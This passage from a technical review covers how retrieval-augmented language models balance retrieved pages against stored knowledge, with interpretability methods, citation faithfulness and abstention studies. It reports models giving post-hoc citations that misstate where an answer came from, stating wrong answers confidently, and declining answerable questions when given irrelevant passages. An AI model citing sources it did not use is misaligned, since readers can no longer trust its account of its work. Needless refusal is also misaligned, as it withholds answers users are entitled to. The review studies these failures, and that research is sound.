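The odds before reading depend on the model's confidence and on the date. A model that was certain of Starmer in December 2025 should be less certain a year later, because prime ministers change. Suppose that this leaves Burnham a 2 percent chance, or odds of about 1 to 49. The fraction on the right describes the reliability of the source. If a government website is 9,900 times as likely to name Burnham when he holds the office as when he doesn't, the odds become about 200 to 1 in his favor. If an anonymous post is only ten times as likely to do so, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against him. (These figures are invented too.)

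A second page should count as full additional evidence only if it is independent of the first, because ten copies of one news report are hardly better evidence than one.

### How far models follow such a rule

The experiments above show that models' answers depend to some extent on their own confidence and on how plausible a claim is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source also affects their answers. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting details about fictional people, places and events, so the weights could not contain the answer. Each table named an invented source. Eleven of the models favored information from both government agencies and newspapers over information from private individuals and social media users.

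But repetition could reverse this preference. When the input included the same table twice, both times from the same social media user, all the models favored it over the government's table. When a single table named two different users as its sources, the models favored the government's. By the rule above, they should have given more weight to two people who agree than to one person repeated, but they did the opposite. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, further training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80 percent.

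When neither table named a source, nothing in the input could settle the question, yet nine of the 13 models gave the option "Can't be answered" a probability of 20 percent or less. Reasoning before answering might have helped, but the researchers did not allow it.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tests models with conflicting text summaries, figures and forecasts from outside tools. It reports that models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about which source was reliable. Favoring recent evidence works well for finding the current prime minister but badly for settled facts, where a new anonymous post should not outrank an old official record.

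### What swapped names leave out

These experiments can't show how often search results mislead a model. Wu and colleagues made up to ten false versions of each document, and they warn that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. False pages on the web also differ from altered test passages. A popular myth probably appears in the training text as well as in the search results, so the model may have learned it, in which case the page would not contradict the model. Experiments that start from questions the model answers correctly leave out such cases.

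Many test passages also lack information a careful reader would use. The passages from Lai and Huang name no source, and the models received them one at a time. If a model repeats an unsigned report about an event after its training cutoff, it has not clearly made a mistake, because it has no other evidence. It could still express some doubt. A search engine usually returns several pages with names and dates, and a search agent can look for another source.

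Swapping names in an accurate passage also mainly tests the case where the page is wrong. The case where the weights are out of date gets much less attention. Even the questions about later events in *FutureBench* mostly concern things the models had never learned, not facts that had changed. The prompt that protected GPT-5.1 from false passages told it that a passage contradicting its knowledge was probably wrong. On the prime minister question, the same prompt would make the model with the December 2025 cutoff more likely to reject the government's page and answer "Keir Starmer".

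Jeripity Venkata cites research by Hagström and colleagues showing that findings from artificial conflicts do not reliably carry over to real retrieval systems. The Wikipedia swap by Lewis and colleagues used real pages and real changes of officeholder, but it included no competing websites.

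## Tracing an answer to the weights or to the retrieved text

Suppose the model in the running example had a later training cutoff and had learned that Andy Burnham is prime minister. It then receives the government page and answers "Andy Burnham". The name is in both the weights and the page, so the answer doesn't show which one supplied it. The experiments with swapped names avoid this problem by making the two sources disagree, but their results may not hold when the sources agree.

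The origin of the answer still matters because Burnham will eventually leave office. Once the page changes, a model that copies the name from it will give the new name, while a model that relies on its weights will still give Burnham's.

The simplest test is to remove the page and ask again. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) expresses the result as a counterfactual attribution score:

score = P(claim | page present) − P(claim | page removed)

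If the model gives "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.98 with the page and 0.95 without it (invented figures), the score is 0.03, so the page made almost no difference to the outcome. But the model may have copied the name from the page when it was there and recalled the name only when the page was gone. To find out what happened in the run with the page, researchers have to examine the model's computation.

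### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of dozens of layers. The network keeps a vector for each input token, and each layer adds to these vectors. The running total is called the residual stream.

Attention heads move information between tokens. To update one token's vector, a head computes an attention score for that token and each one before it, with the scores adding up to 1. It then adds information from those tokens to the vector, in proportion to their scores. Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, process each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

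The usual account is that attention heads copy from the input and feed-forward layers supply stored facts. When the input includes the government page, some heads attend strongly to the word "Burnham" and copy it into the residual stream. Without the page, feed-forward layers that process the words "prime minister of the United Kingdom" add information that favors the name learned in training.

This is a simplification, because attention heads also have weights, and feed-forward layers also process information that heads have copied from the page. Every answer depends on both kinds of component, so tracing an answer means finding where the name itself came from.

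One common tool is the logit lens, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the network's final conversion from vector to token predictions. This shows roughly what the network would predict if it ended at that layer. If the top prediction is "Starmer" after layer 15 and "Burnham" after layer 25, something in layers 16 to 25 changed it.

### Restoring and blocking information

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied two standard methods to retrieval. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Microsoft's Phi-2 on 1,209 unfinished factual sentences, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", with and without a passage written by GPT-4 that contained the answer once. Both models are now outdated, but later studies use the same kinds of intervention.

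Causal tracing requires three runs. Researchers first run the model normally and save its internal values. They then run it again with the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", scrambled, which lowers the probability of "Seattle". Finally, they repeat the scrambled run but restore one of the saved values. If much of the lost probability returns, the answer depended on information at that point in the network.

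Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled the subject and then restored feed-forward values at its last token. This raised the probability of Llama 2's answer by 0.2 on average without a passage, but by only 0.0375 with one. They concluded that the model hardly uses its stored knowledge when a passage is available. However, in the runs with a passage they also scrambled the whole passage, so restoring one value would probably have recovered less of the probability regardless of how much the model used its stored knowledge. The comparison also used only 50 sentences.

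Attention knockout stops information from passing directly between two tokens by setting the attention score between them to zero. When the researchers blocked the path from the subject in the question to the last token, the answer's probability fell by less than 5 percent in both Llama 2 and Phi-2. Blocking the path from the answer in the retrieved passage to the last token lowered the probability by up to 20 percent in Llama 2 and 25 percent in Phi-2.

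The passage therefore mattered more than the subject of the question. But most of the probability remained even when the answer in the passage was blocked. This test can't show whether the name reached the last token indirectly, through tokens that had picked it up in earlier layers, or came from the weights.

### Scoring the two sources

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate scores for the weights and the retrieved text to detect hallucinations, which it defines as statements that the retrieved text contradicts or does not support. By this definition, a true fact recalled from the weights can count as a hallucination.

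The external context score measures how closely the text a head attends to matches what the model is writing. For each head, the researchers take the 10 percent of tokens in the retrieved text with the highest attention scores and average their last-layer vectors. They compare this average, e, with the last-layer vector x of the token being processed:

external context score = (e · x) / (|e| × |x|)

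The dot stands for the same multiplication that retrievers use to score passages, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the prediction. The researchers apply the logit lens just before the layer and just after it, then compare the two sets of probabilities using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

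parametric knowledge score = ½ Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q × log₂(q/m)

Here p is a token's probability before the layer, q is its probability after it, and m is the average of the two. The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The score is 0 if the layer leaves every probability unchanged and 1 if no token has a nonzero probability both before and after it.

Suppose a feed-forward layer lowers the probability of "Burnham" from 0.8 to 0.4, with "Starmer" taking the rest both before and after. The score is about 0.12, and it would be the same if the layer raised "Burnham" from 0.4 to 0.8. A high score therefore shows that the layer changed the prediction, but not that it supplied a stored fact or moved the answer away from the page.

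The researchers computed both scores for Llama 2 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher external context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Hallucinated answers had higher parametric knowledge scores, particularly in the later layers. A further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text but that the model lost the information later.

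The detector sums the parametric knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts the external context scores of selected heads, with a multiplier for each group. On RAGTruth, the better of its two versions reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.82 for three Llama models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the best rival methods. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The gain was modest on RAGTruth but larger for two of the models on another dataset.

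The researchers also made truthful answers less probable by adding noise to the attention scores of heads that tend to copy, and by amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Doing the same to other heads and layers had much less effect. In a separate test, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened those feed-forward layers whenever the detector's score was high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful than the originals. These components do affect whether an answer agrees with its documents, but the experiments don't show where a particular fact came from.

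*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) computed the same scores for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small Alibaba model, on questions about company financial reports. A classifier trained on the scores for 7,799 sentences from 1,852 answers caught 90 percent of the hallucinated answers, but only 64 percent of the answers it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-5, given only the text, the answer and instructions to check them, caught 93 percent, and 77 percent of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

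The classifier also worked on answers written by GPT-4.1 mini, which Tan and colleagues scored by running the finished text through Qwen3-0.6B. It caught 94 percent of the hallucinated answers, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5, though it again raised many more false alarms. Because Qwen3-0.6B is small, the classifier can flag answers for review with little compute. But its scores are based on the internal state of Qwen3-0.6B, not of the model that wrote the answer. They can indicate whether a document supports a sentence, but not whether GPT-4.1 mini copied the sentence or recalled it.

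Earlier work found that the heads most closely associated with truthful answers in Llama 2 were often copying heads. Tan and colleagues found no such correlation in Qwen3-0.6B and used all the heads instead.

### Four stages and two groups of neurons

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, followed information from the passage through successive layers of Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. The passages contained the correct answer but overlapped little with what the model generated without retrieved text. In each layer, they added up the attention scores linking the answer words in the passage to the rest of the passage, to the question, and to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

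They divided the process into four overlapping stages. In the early layers, the answer words interact mainly with the rest of the passage (knowledge refinement). The answer words' links to the question then strengthen (elicitation), followed by their links to the end of the prompt (expression). In the last quarter of the layers, those links weaken as the passage's answer competes with the one stored in the weights (contestation).

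The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced the correct answer in the passage with a false one. In the elicitation stage, the links between the answer words and the question were weaker with less relevant passages. Cutting these links there also had a larger effect when the passage was relevant, so the model may assess relevance at this stage. The evidence for competition in the last stage is less direct. The researchers inferred it partly from a second measure, which suggested that stronger links to the passage would still have helped at a point where the actual links were weakening.

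They then looked for individual neurons associated with each source. A neuron here is one unit of a feed-forward layer, and it counts as active when its value is above zero. The researchers measured how often each neuron was active when the model answered closed-book and when it answered with a correct passage. They rescaled the two rates to add up to 1 and calculated the knowledge activation probability entropy, or KAPE:

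KAPE = −(p₁ × log p₁ + p₂ × log p₂)

The rescaled rates are p₁ for closed-book answers and p₂ for answers with a passage. A hypothetical neuron that is active in 60 percent of closed-book answers and 2 percent of answers with a passage has a p₁ of 0.97 and a p₂ of 0.03. With base-2 logarithms, its KAPE is about 0.2, while a neuron equally active in both conditions has a KAPE of 1. The researchers selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest values, then dropped any that were rarely active in either condition.

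To test the selection, they set these neurons to zero in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. The table shows the average share of exactly correct answers on three question sets:

| Documents | All neurons on | "Internal" neurons off | "External" neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 56.0% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| Noisy passages | 16.8% | 13.3% | 18.0% |

With a correct passage, turning off the "external" neurons hurt performance more, but with noisy passages it helped slightly. Both results fit the labels, and the neurons had similar effects on two question sets not used to select them.

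But the control is weak. The same model scored 32.7 percent with no passage, so the noisy passages lowered its score by about 16 points, and turning off the "external" neurons recovered only 1.3 of them. Turning off the "internal" neurons also lowered accuracy when the passage held the answer, which suggests that the model uses these neurons for more than recalling facts. Because the selection compared inputs with and without a passage, some "external" neurons may simply respond to the presence of a long text.

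When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one, the feed-forward layers contributed less to the passage's answer, while the attention heads' contribution hardly changed. This gives some support to the usual picture, since the heads seem to copy whatever name is in the passage and the feed-forward layers seem to contribute more to names that match what the model has learned.

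### Retrieval heads that change with each token

Several of these methods choose a fixed set of components and average over many tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the heads that copy change from one token to the next. They hid a short statement in a long, unrelated document and asked five models to retrieve it. They counted a head as a retrieval head for a given token if its highest attention score fell on a token in the hidden statement and the model then generated that same token.

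In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an average of 13 heads met this definition at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads met it at least once. To measure turnover, the researchers calculated the overlap between successive steps, dividing the number of heads active at both by the number active at either. The overlap was only 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and at most 0.51 for any of the five models.

The researchers then disabled the retrieval heads for each token just before the model generated it. This damaged Llama 3.1's answers far more than disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list of those that copied most often. Disabling up to 20 of the heads selected at each step reduced accuracy from 100 percent to zero. This comparison is a little circular, since the method selects the heads that are attending to the next correct token. Still, an average over a whole answer could easily miss the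 heads that copied a single important name.

When Lin and colleagues disabled some of the retrieval heads, other heads began to copy in their place, though not well enough to preserve the answer. This makes negative results hard to interpret, because if disabling a head doesn't change the answer, the head may have been irrelevant or another head may have started copying instead.

### Suppressing facts or suppressing copies

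Even when an intervention changes the answer as expected, researchers can misread the reason. Earlier studies had found attention heads that seemed to favor true answers over false statements in the prompt, and one study called them "factual recall heads". Campregher, Chen and colleagues re-examined these heads in two old models, GPT-2 and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025).

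A typical prompt stated that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then began the same sentence again for the model to complete. GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of 10,000 such prompts. Multiplying certain attention scores in two heads by ten raised the number to 5,274. The model appears to have switched from using the text to using stored knowledge.

The researchers then put true statements in the prompts instead. Strengthening the heads reduced the share of correct answers to below 70 percent in both models, which should not have happened if the heads suppressed only falsehoods. The heads apparently suppress copying whether the copied statement is true or false.

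Many of GPT-2's correct answers may not have come from stored knowledge either. In 62 percent of its prompts, the subject contained the answer, as "Volvo B58" contains "Volvo". With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 percent of these prompts but only 23 percent of the others. The difference was much smaller for Pythia, so it probably recalled more of its answers.

A head's role can also depend on the topic. Campregher and colleagues found a head in Pythia that promoted the false statement in the prompt when the answer was a place, and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect over all the questions was close to zero, so it would have seemed irrelevant in a study that looked only at averages.

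### Documents turned into weights

Some experimental systems blur the distinction between the weights and the retrieved text. Parametric retrieval converts each document into a small set of changes to the model's weights, called an adapter. For each question, the system retrieves the adapters for the matching documents, adds them to the weights, and generates an answer without putting the documents in the input. It can then remove those adapters and use others for the next question.

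*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) examines how adapters add a document's knowledge to a model. In the standard version, the model writes a paraphrase of the document and three questions with answers. A short round of training on this material sets the adapter's weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

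The researchers tested the method on 600 questions about 300 news articles published after the models' training cutoffs. They supplied the right passages directly, so the results do not depend on a search engine. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Model | No documents | Adapters | Text in the input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.5% | 64.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% |
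| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.8% | 20.3% | 69.8% | 77.2% |

Adapters alone were a poor replacement for the text. They transferred some facts, including one the model could not have learned in its original training, about an injury in an accident. But they lost most of the detail, and they worked best when combined with the text.

Some of the benefit of adapters may come from practice at answering questions rather than from the documents. Tang and colleagues also trained a single general adapter on sample questions and answers. On a test of questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 28.3 percent with the text alone, 40.0 percent with the text and document adapters, and 47.3 percent with the text and the general adapter. The 7-billion-weight model, however, scored higher with the document adapters (64.0 percent) than with the general one (54.3 percent).

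Adapters also raised the parametric knowledge score from ReDeEP, mostly in the late layers. The higher score correctly reflects that feed-forward layers are changing the prediction more, but part of what they add here comes from a document retrieved for this question, so information in the weights was not necessarily learned in training. An adapter made from the government page could lead the model to answer "Andy Burnham" with no page in its input, and a tester who didn't know about the adapter would record a correct closed-book answer.

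For such systems, it is useful to record which document each adapter came from and when the system added it. The operator can then remove the adapter and ask the question again, as one would after removing a page from the input.

### Why a citation is not proof

Many systems add citations to their answers, but a model can recall an answer from its weights and then cite a page that happens to agree with it, so a citation doesn't establish where the answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish between correct and faithful citations in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it. They use the term "post-rationalization" for finding a citation to support an answer the model already had.

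Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. After the model answered a question, they took a short phrase it had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and asked again. In the cases where the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 57 percent of the time if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and 12 percent of the time if it was random.

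The 57 percent is how often the model in the experiment cited documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. *The Deterministic Horizon* presents it as the share of citations in current systems that models add after the fact, but the share among ordinary citations could be much lower or higher.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

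Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of the cited sentences on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. The rate without the added words was zero, because the model had not cited those passages for those sentences. In another version of the test, the researchers added the words to passages that the model had already cited for something else. The model cited 79 to 90 percent of these passages again, compared with all of them when the words were not added.

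The researchers also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. This is unsurprising, since the training did not reward accurate citations. But the agents received fixed passages and could not search, so they might behave differently in normal use. The study could also have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points.

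Khan and Bhuyan point out another possible reading of their results. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and after the change the cartoon summary contained the words of the answer, so citing it could count as following instructions. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from the weights. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then chosen the citation by matching words.

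van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at how the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 decides whether to add a citation. They gave it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped internal values between the two runs and measured whether the model became more likely to follow its answer with a citation or with a period.

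Much of the decision depended on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Increasing the output of the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and hardly affected answer accuracy. In another test, reducing the output of selected components by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

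If an operator can add or remove citations while leaving the answers almost unchanged, the model must produce citations and answers at least partly separately. However, this experiment used one model and very simple questions, and longer answers with several sources may work differently.

A citation can still be useful. If the government page lists Burnham as prime minister, a reader can confirm the answer there, whether or not the model used the page.

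### What the methods can show about one answer

Parts of a single answer can come from different sources. In "Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester", the name might come from the government page and the earlier job from the weights. Researchers therefore have to trace each claim separately, and a score averaged over the whole answer can hide the difference.

For one claim from an open model, an intervention that changes the answer can provide strong evidence that the answer depended on what was removed or disabled. If the model says "Burnham" with the page in its input and "Starmer" without it, the first answer depended on the page. If the model says "Burnham" both times, the page was not necessary, but the model may still have used it. Knockouts and disabled heads have the same weakness, because information can take another route through the network. Internal scores can at best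 make one explanation more likely. Even for detecting unsupported answers, ReDeEP's scores rank up to a quarter of pairs of supported and unsupported answers in the wrong order on RAGTruth.

Much less is possible with the large models that most people use. Outsiders can't inspect the internal values of GPT-6 or Claude, and most of the experiments on internal values described here used models with fewer than 14 billion weights. Wang and colleagues measured attention in models with up to 70 billion weights, but they tested their neuron method only on the 8-billion-weight Llama and a smaller Qwen model. A method developed on these models, with one short passage and a one-word answer, may not identify the source of a claim in a long answer from a much larger model.

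Outsiders can still remove a page and ask again if they control the documents. With live web search, the system may find another page that gives the same name. Answers from search agents are harder to trace because the agents' own queries and reasoning become part of the input. An agent might recall Burnham's name, search for it, find a page that confirms it, and copy it from its own notes. The last step would look like copying from retrieved text, although the name first came from the weights. A log of the agent's queries, notes and search results would at least show whether the name appeared in the agent's own writing before it appeared in a retrieved page.

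## Whether a model can tell that it lacks the answer

A model's ability to answer a question is separate from its ability to recognize whether it has the answer. It can produce a correct answer and assign it a low probability, or state a wrong one as fact. In December 2026, the model with the December 2025 cutoff still answers "Keir Starmer" with high confidence, although its training text provides no evidence about events after the cutoff.

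Without retrieval, the model only has to judge whether its memory contains the answer. With retrieval, it must also judge whether the passages contain an answer and whether they are reliable and current. If a question, such as which office Burnham held in 2020, needs one fact from memory and another from the passages, the model must judge whether the two together are enough. A mistake in any of these judgments can lead it to answer when it should decline, or to decline a question it could have answered.

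### Judgments before and after answering

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this ability in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*. They asked five models, all now superseded, to state before answering whether they could answer the question or would give up, and after answering whether their answer was correct. The table shows the results for GPT-4 on Natural Questions and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, with passages from a vector retriever.

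| | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, with passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34.6% | 43.6% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| Gave up beforehand | 15.2% | 12.6% | 8.8% | 7.2% |
| Judged its answer correct | 90.2% | 66.4% | 93.0% | 85.8% |
| Judgment was accurate | 38.9% | 50.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

On Natural Questions, retrieval raised GPT-4's accuracy and lowered its confidence, which cut the gap between them from 56 to 23 points. Ren and colleagues concluded that retrieval improves a model's awareness of its limits. But when most of a model's answers are wrong, approving fewer of them makes its judgments more accurate, even if it chooses which to approve at random. Random judgments with the same approval rates would have been accurate 37.6 percent of the time without passages and 47.9 percent with them, only slightly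 below the actual figures. On TriviaQA, the overall accuracy of the judgments did not change, but it was 13 points better than random with passages and 4 points better without them.

The judgments made before answering were more informative. When given passages, GPT-4 correctly answered 47.6 percent of the Natural Questions items it had said it could answer and 15.9 percent of those it had given up on. But it gave up far too rarely. The scoring exaggerates this problem somewhat, because it required an exact match with the answer key and so counted some correct but differently worded answers as errors.

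Retrieval lowered GPT-4's accuracy on TriviaQA by almost 7 points. Ren and colleagues read through answers that retrieval had turned from right to wrong and found that the models had often taken incorrect content from the passages. GPT-4 already knew most of the answers, so the passages could mislead it on more questions than they could help with.

### Sufficient context

A model that could detect when its passages lack the answer could fall back on memory or decline to answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to measure whether passages contain enough information. It defines passages as sufficient if they support a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

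A plausible answer does not have to be true. A 2025 article that names Starmer as prime minister would usually count as sufficient, so a model could judge sufficiency perfectly and still give an outdated answer.

The researchers had a language model judge whether each question's passages were sufficient to answer it, without giving the model the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, agreed with human labels in 93 percent of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the correct answer appeared in the text agreed with the labels in 81 percent of cases, but that method requires having the answer. The researchers then rated three question sets. In Musique, whose questions require two to four facts, the passages were rated insufficient for 55.4 percent of the questions.

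GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well when the passages were sufficient, but when they failed, they usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Refusals and wrong answers became more common when the passages were insufficient. Claude declined more often than the other two and answered fewer questions correctly.

The models also declined less often with retrieval. Claude abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without passages and 52 percent with them, while GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4 to 31.2 percent. Gemini's fell from 100 to 18.6 percent, but the prompt for these tests told models to answer only from the search results. A model that followed that instruction would decline every question when there were no results, so Gemini's 100 percent may have little to do with how it judged its own knowledge.

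Fewer refusals do not always mean more errors. For two small open models, Joren and colleagues published the full breakdown:

| Model and questions | Passages | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | No | 2.8% | 76.4% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | Yes | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | No | 18.8% | 57.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | Yes | 36.8% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
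| Mistral 7B, Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Errors rose in only one of the four comparisons, Llama on Musique. In the other three, retrieval reduced wrong answers and increased correct ones.

A system that declined whenever its passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers. The leading models answered 35 to 62 percent of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient. The researchers think most of these answers came from what the models had learned in training. In other cases, a model guessed correctly between two options, or the passages contained one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training.

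Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals. A smaller model rated whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question, and the answering model estimated the probability that its own answer was correct. A simple statistical model used both to predict errors, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk was above a chosen threshold. Adding the rating made a larger share of the system's answers correct than using the answering model's confidence alone, with maximum gains of 2 to 10 percent depending on the model and question set. It did not help Gemma 27B on Musique.

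Training the small models to say "I don't know" worked less well. In 400 of the 2,000 training examples, all with insufficient passages, the researchers replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training, Llama declined 38.8 percent of the Musique questions, fewer than before, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8 to 36.2 percent. Sun and colleagues got more refusals from their training, perhaps because they chose examples based on the model's own knowledge as well as the passages.

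### Irrelevant passages and needless refusals

A later study, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), seems to show the opposite problem. Small open models declined to answer too often when none of their passages was relevant. The researchers first sampled 16 answers to each question, without passages, to establish what a model knew. They then added ten passages that resembled the question but did not answer it.

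In the test, Qwen2.5-7B declined none of the questions it knew when given no passages, and it answered 22 percent of them incorrectly. With ten irrelevant passages, it declined 36 percent of the same questions and answered 50 percent incorrectly, leaving about 15 percent correct. When one of the ten passages was relevant, it declined no questions and answered 86 percent of all the questions correctly.

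The two studies measured different changes. Joren and colleagues compared no passages with ordinary search results, many of which were helpful, and their models often declined to answer without passages. Zhou and colleagues compared no passages with useless ones, and their model declined only 2.7 percent of all questions without passages, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. That model also gave many more wrong answers with useless passages, which fits the finding that models often answer when their passages are insufficient.

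GPT-4 showed both patterns in the tests by Ren and colleagues. It gave up on 15.2 percent of Natural Questions items without passages and 12.6 percent with ordinary search results. It gave up on 39.2 percent with ten passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and on 71.4 percent with ten random passages. When it had to answer, however, it got 34.4 percent right with the random passages, almost the same as with none. The knowledge was still available, but whether GPT-4 gave up seems to have depended on the passages rather than on that knowledge.

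Some training makes a model more likely to decline questions it can answer. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen on questions without passages, with "I don't know" as the target for those it could not answer. Given ten irrelevant passages, the trained model declined 68 percent of the questions it knew. When the training examples also included irrelevant passages, it declined 27 percent.

The researchers also tried checking the model's memory first. Their system samples answers without passages and keeps the most common one if the samples agree closely enough. Otherwise, it measures how much adding the passages changes the agreement, and declines to answer if neither source seems adequate. For the untrained model, this reduced needless refusals from 77 to 28 percent compared with a single confidence threshold, and raised overall accuracy from 43.7 to 52.3 percent. But the test used only irrelevant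 passages, which helps any method that favors memory.

### Questions that no search can answer

Some questions have no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but correct refusals on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Thakur and colleagues saw a similar fall when models searched the Minecraft wiki again.

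One reason may be that documents mostly record what people know. Few pages state that nobody knows something, and only 13 to 22 percent of the passages retrieved for the unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. GPT-4o mini declined to answer 91 percent of the time when all the relevant evidence indicated that there was no answer, but only 18 percent of the time when all of it seemed to support one. This comparison used whatever passages each question retrieved, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Adding ten artificial documents per question that explained why it had no answer raised correct refusals by only 3.6 points on average, possibly because these documents ranked too low in the results.

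### When to search

A model that lacks an answer does not have to decline if it can search. Ideally, it would search when:

P(correct with search) − P(correct without search) > cost

The cost covers time and money, expressed on the same scale as the value of a correct answer. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) refer to the difference on the left as the utility of a search. They distinguish utility from need, where a model needs a search if it can't answer adequately alone. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search engine will return, which the model has to predict.

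Most methods therefore estimate whether the model needs outside information and assume that search will help. The simplest is to ask the model whether it is sure and retrieve only if it isn't. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?* that models were too confident for this to work well. After the researchers used several methods to reduce overconfidence, selective retrieval matched or outperformed constant retrieval with far fewer searches.

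Ren and colleagues had less success with ChatGPT. When it decided from memory whether it needed passages, its accuracy on Natural Questions was lower than when it used passages for every question. Its accuracy was higher than that baseline when it had the passages while deciding whether to use them, but by then the system had already run the search.

A system can also measure confidence by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, sample 30 answers and calculate:

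certainty = 1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here k is the number of different answers and p is each answer's share of the samples. H is the entropy, which is highest when all the answers are equally common. If the answer is Starmer in 27 samples and Burnham in 3, H is 0.47, k is 2, and the certainty is 0.53. If it is Starmer in all 30, the model counts as certain.

Sampling 30 answers for every user question would take more resources than most searches, so Zhang and colleagues did it only once, for a set of training questions. They labeled a question "known" if its score was above 0.9 and "unknown" otherwise, then trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2 model to predict the label from the question alone. When a user asks a question, the system searches Google only if this classifier predicts "unknown". The researchers also trained a version on labels based on the share of the 30 answers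 that were correct. The table gives averages over 11 question sets, alongside the score for searching at random at the same rate.

| Method | Questions searched | Score | Random searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 53.4 | – |
| Ask the model | 65.9% | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Classifier, labels from correctness | 67.5% | 78.8 | 74.7 |
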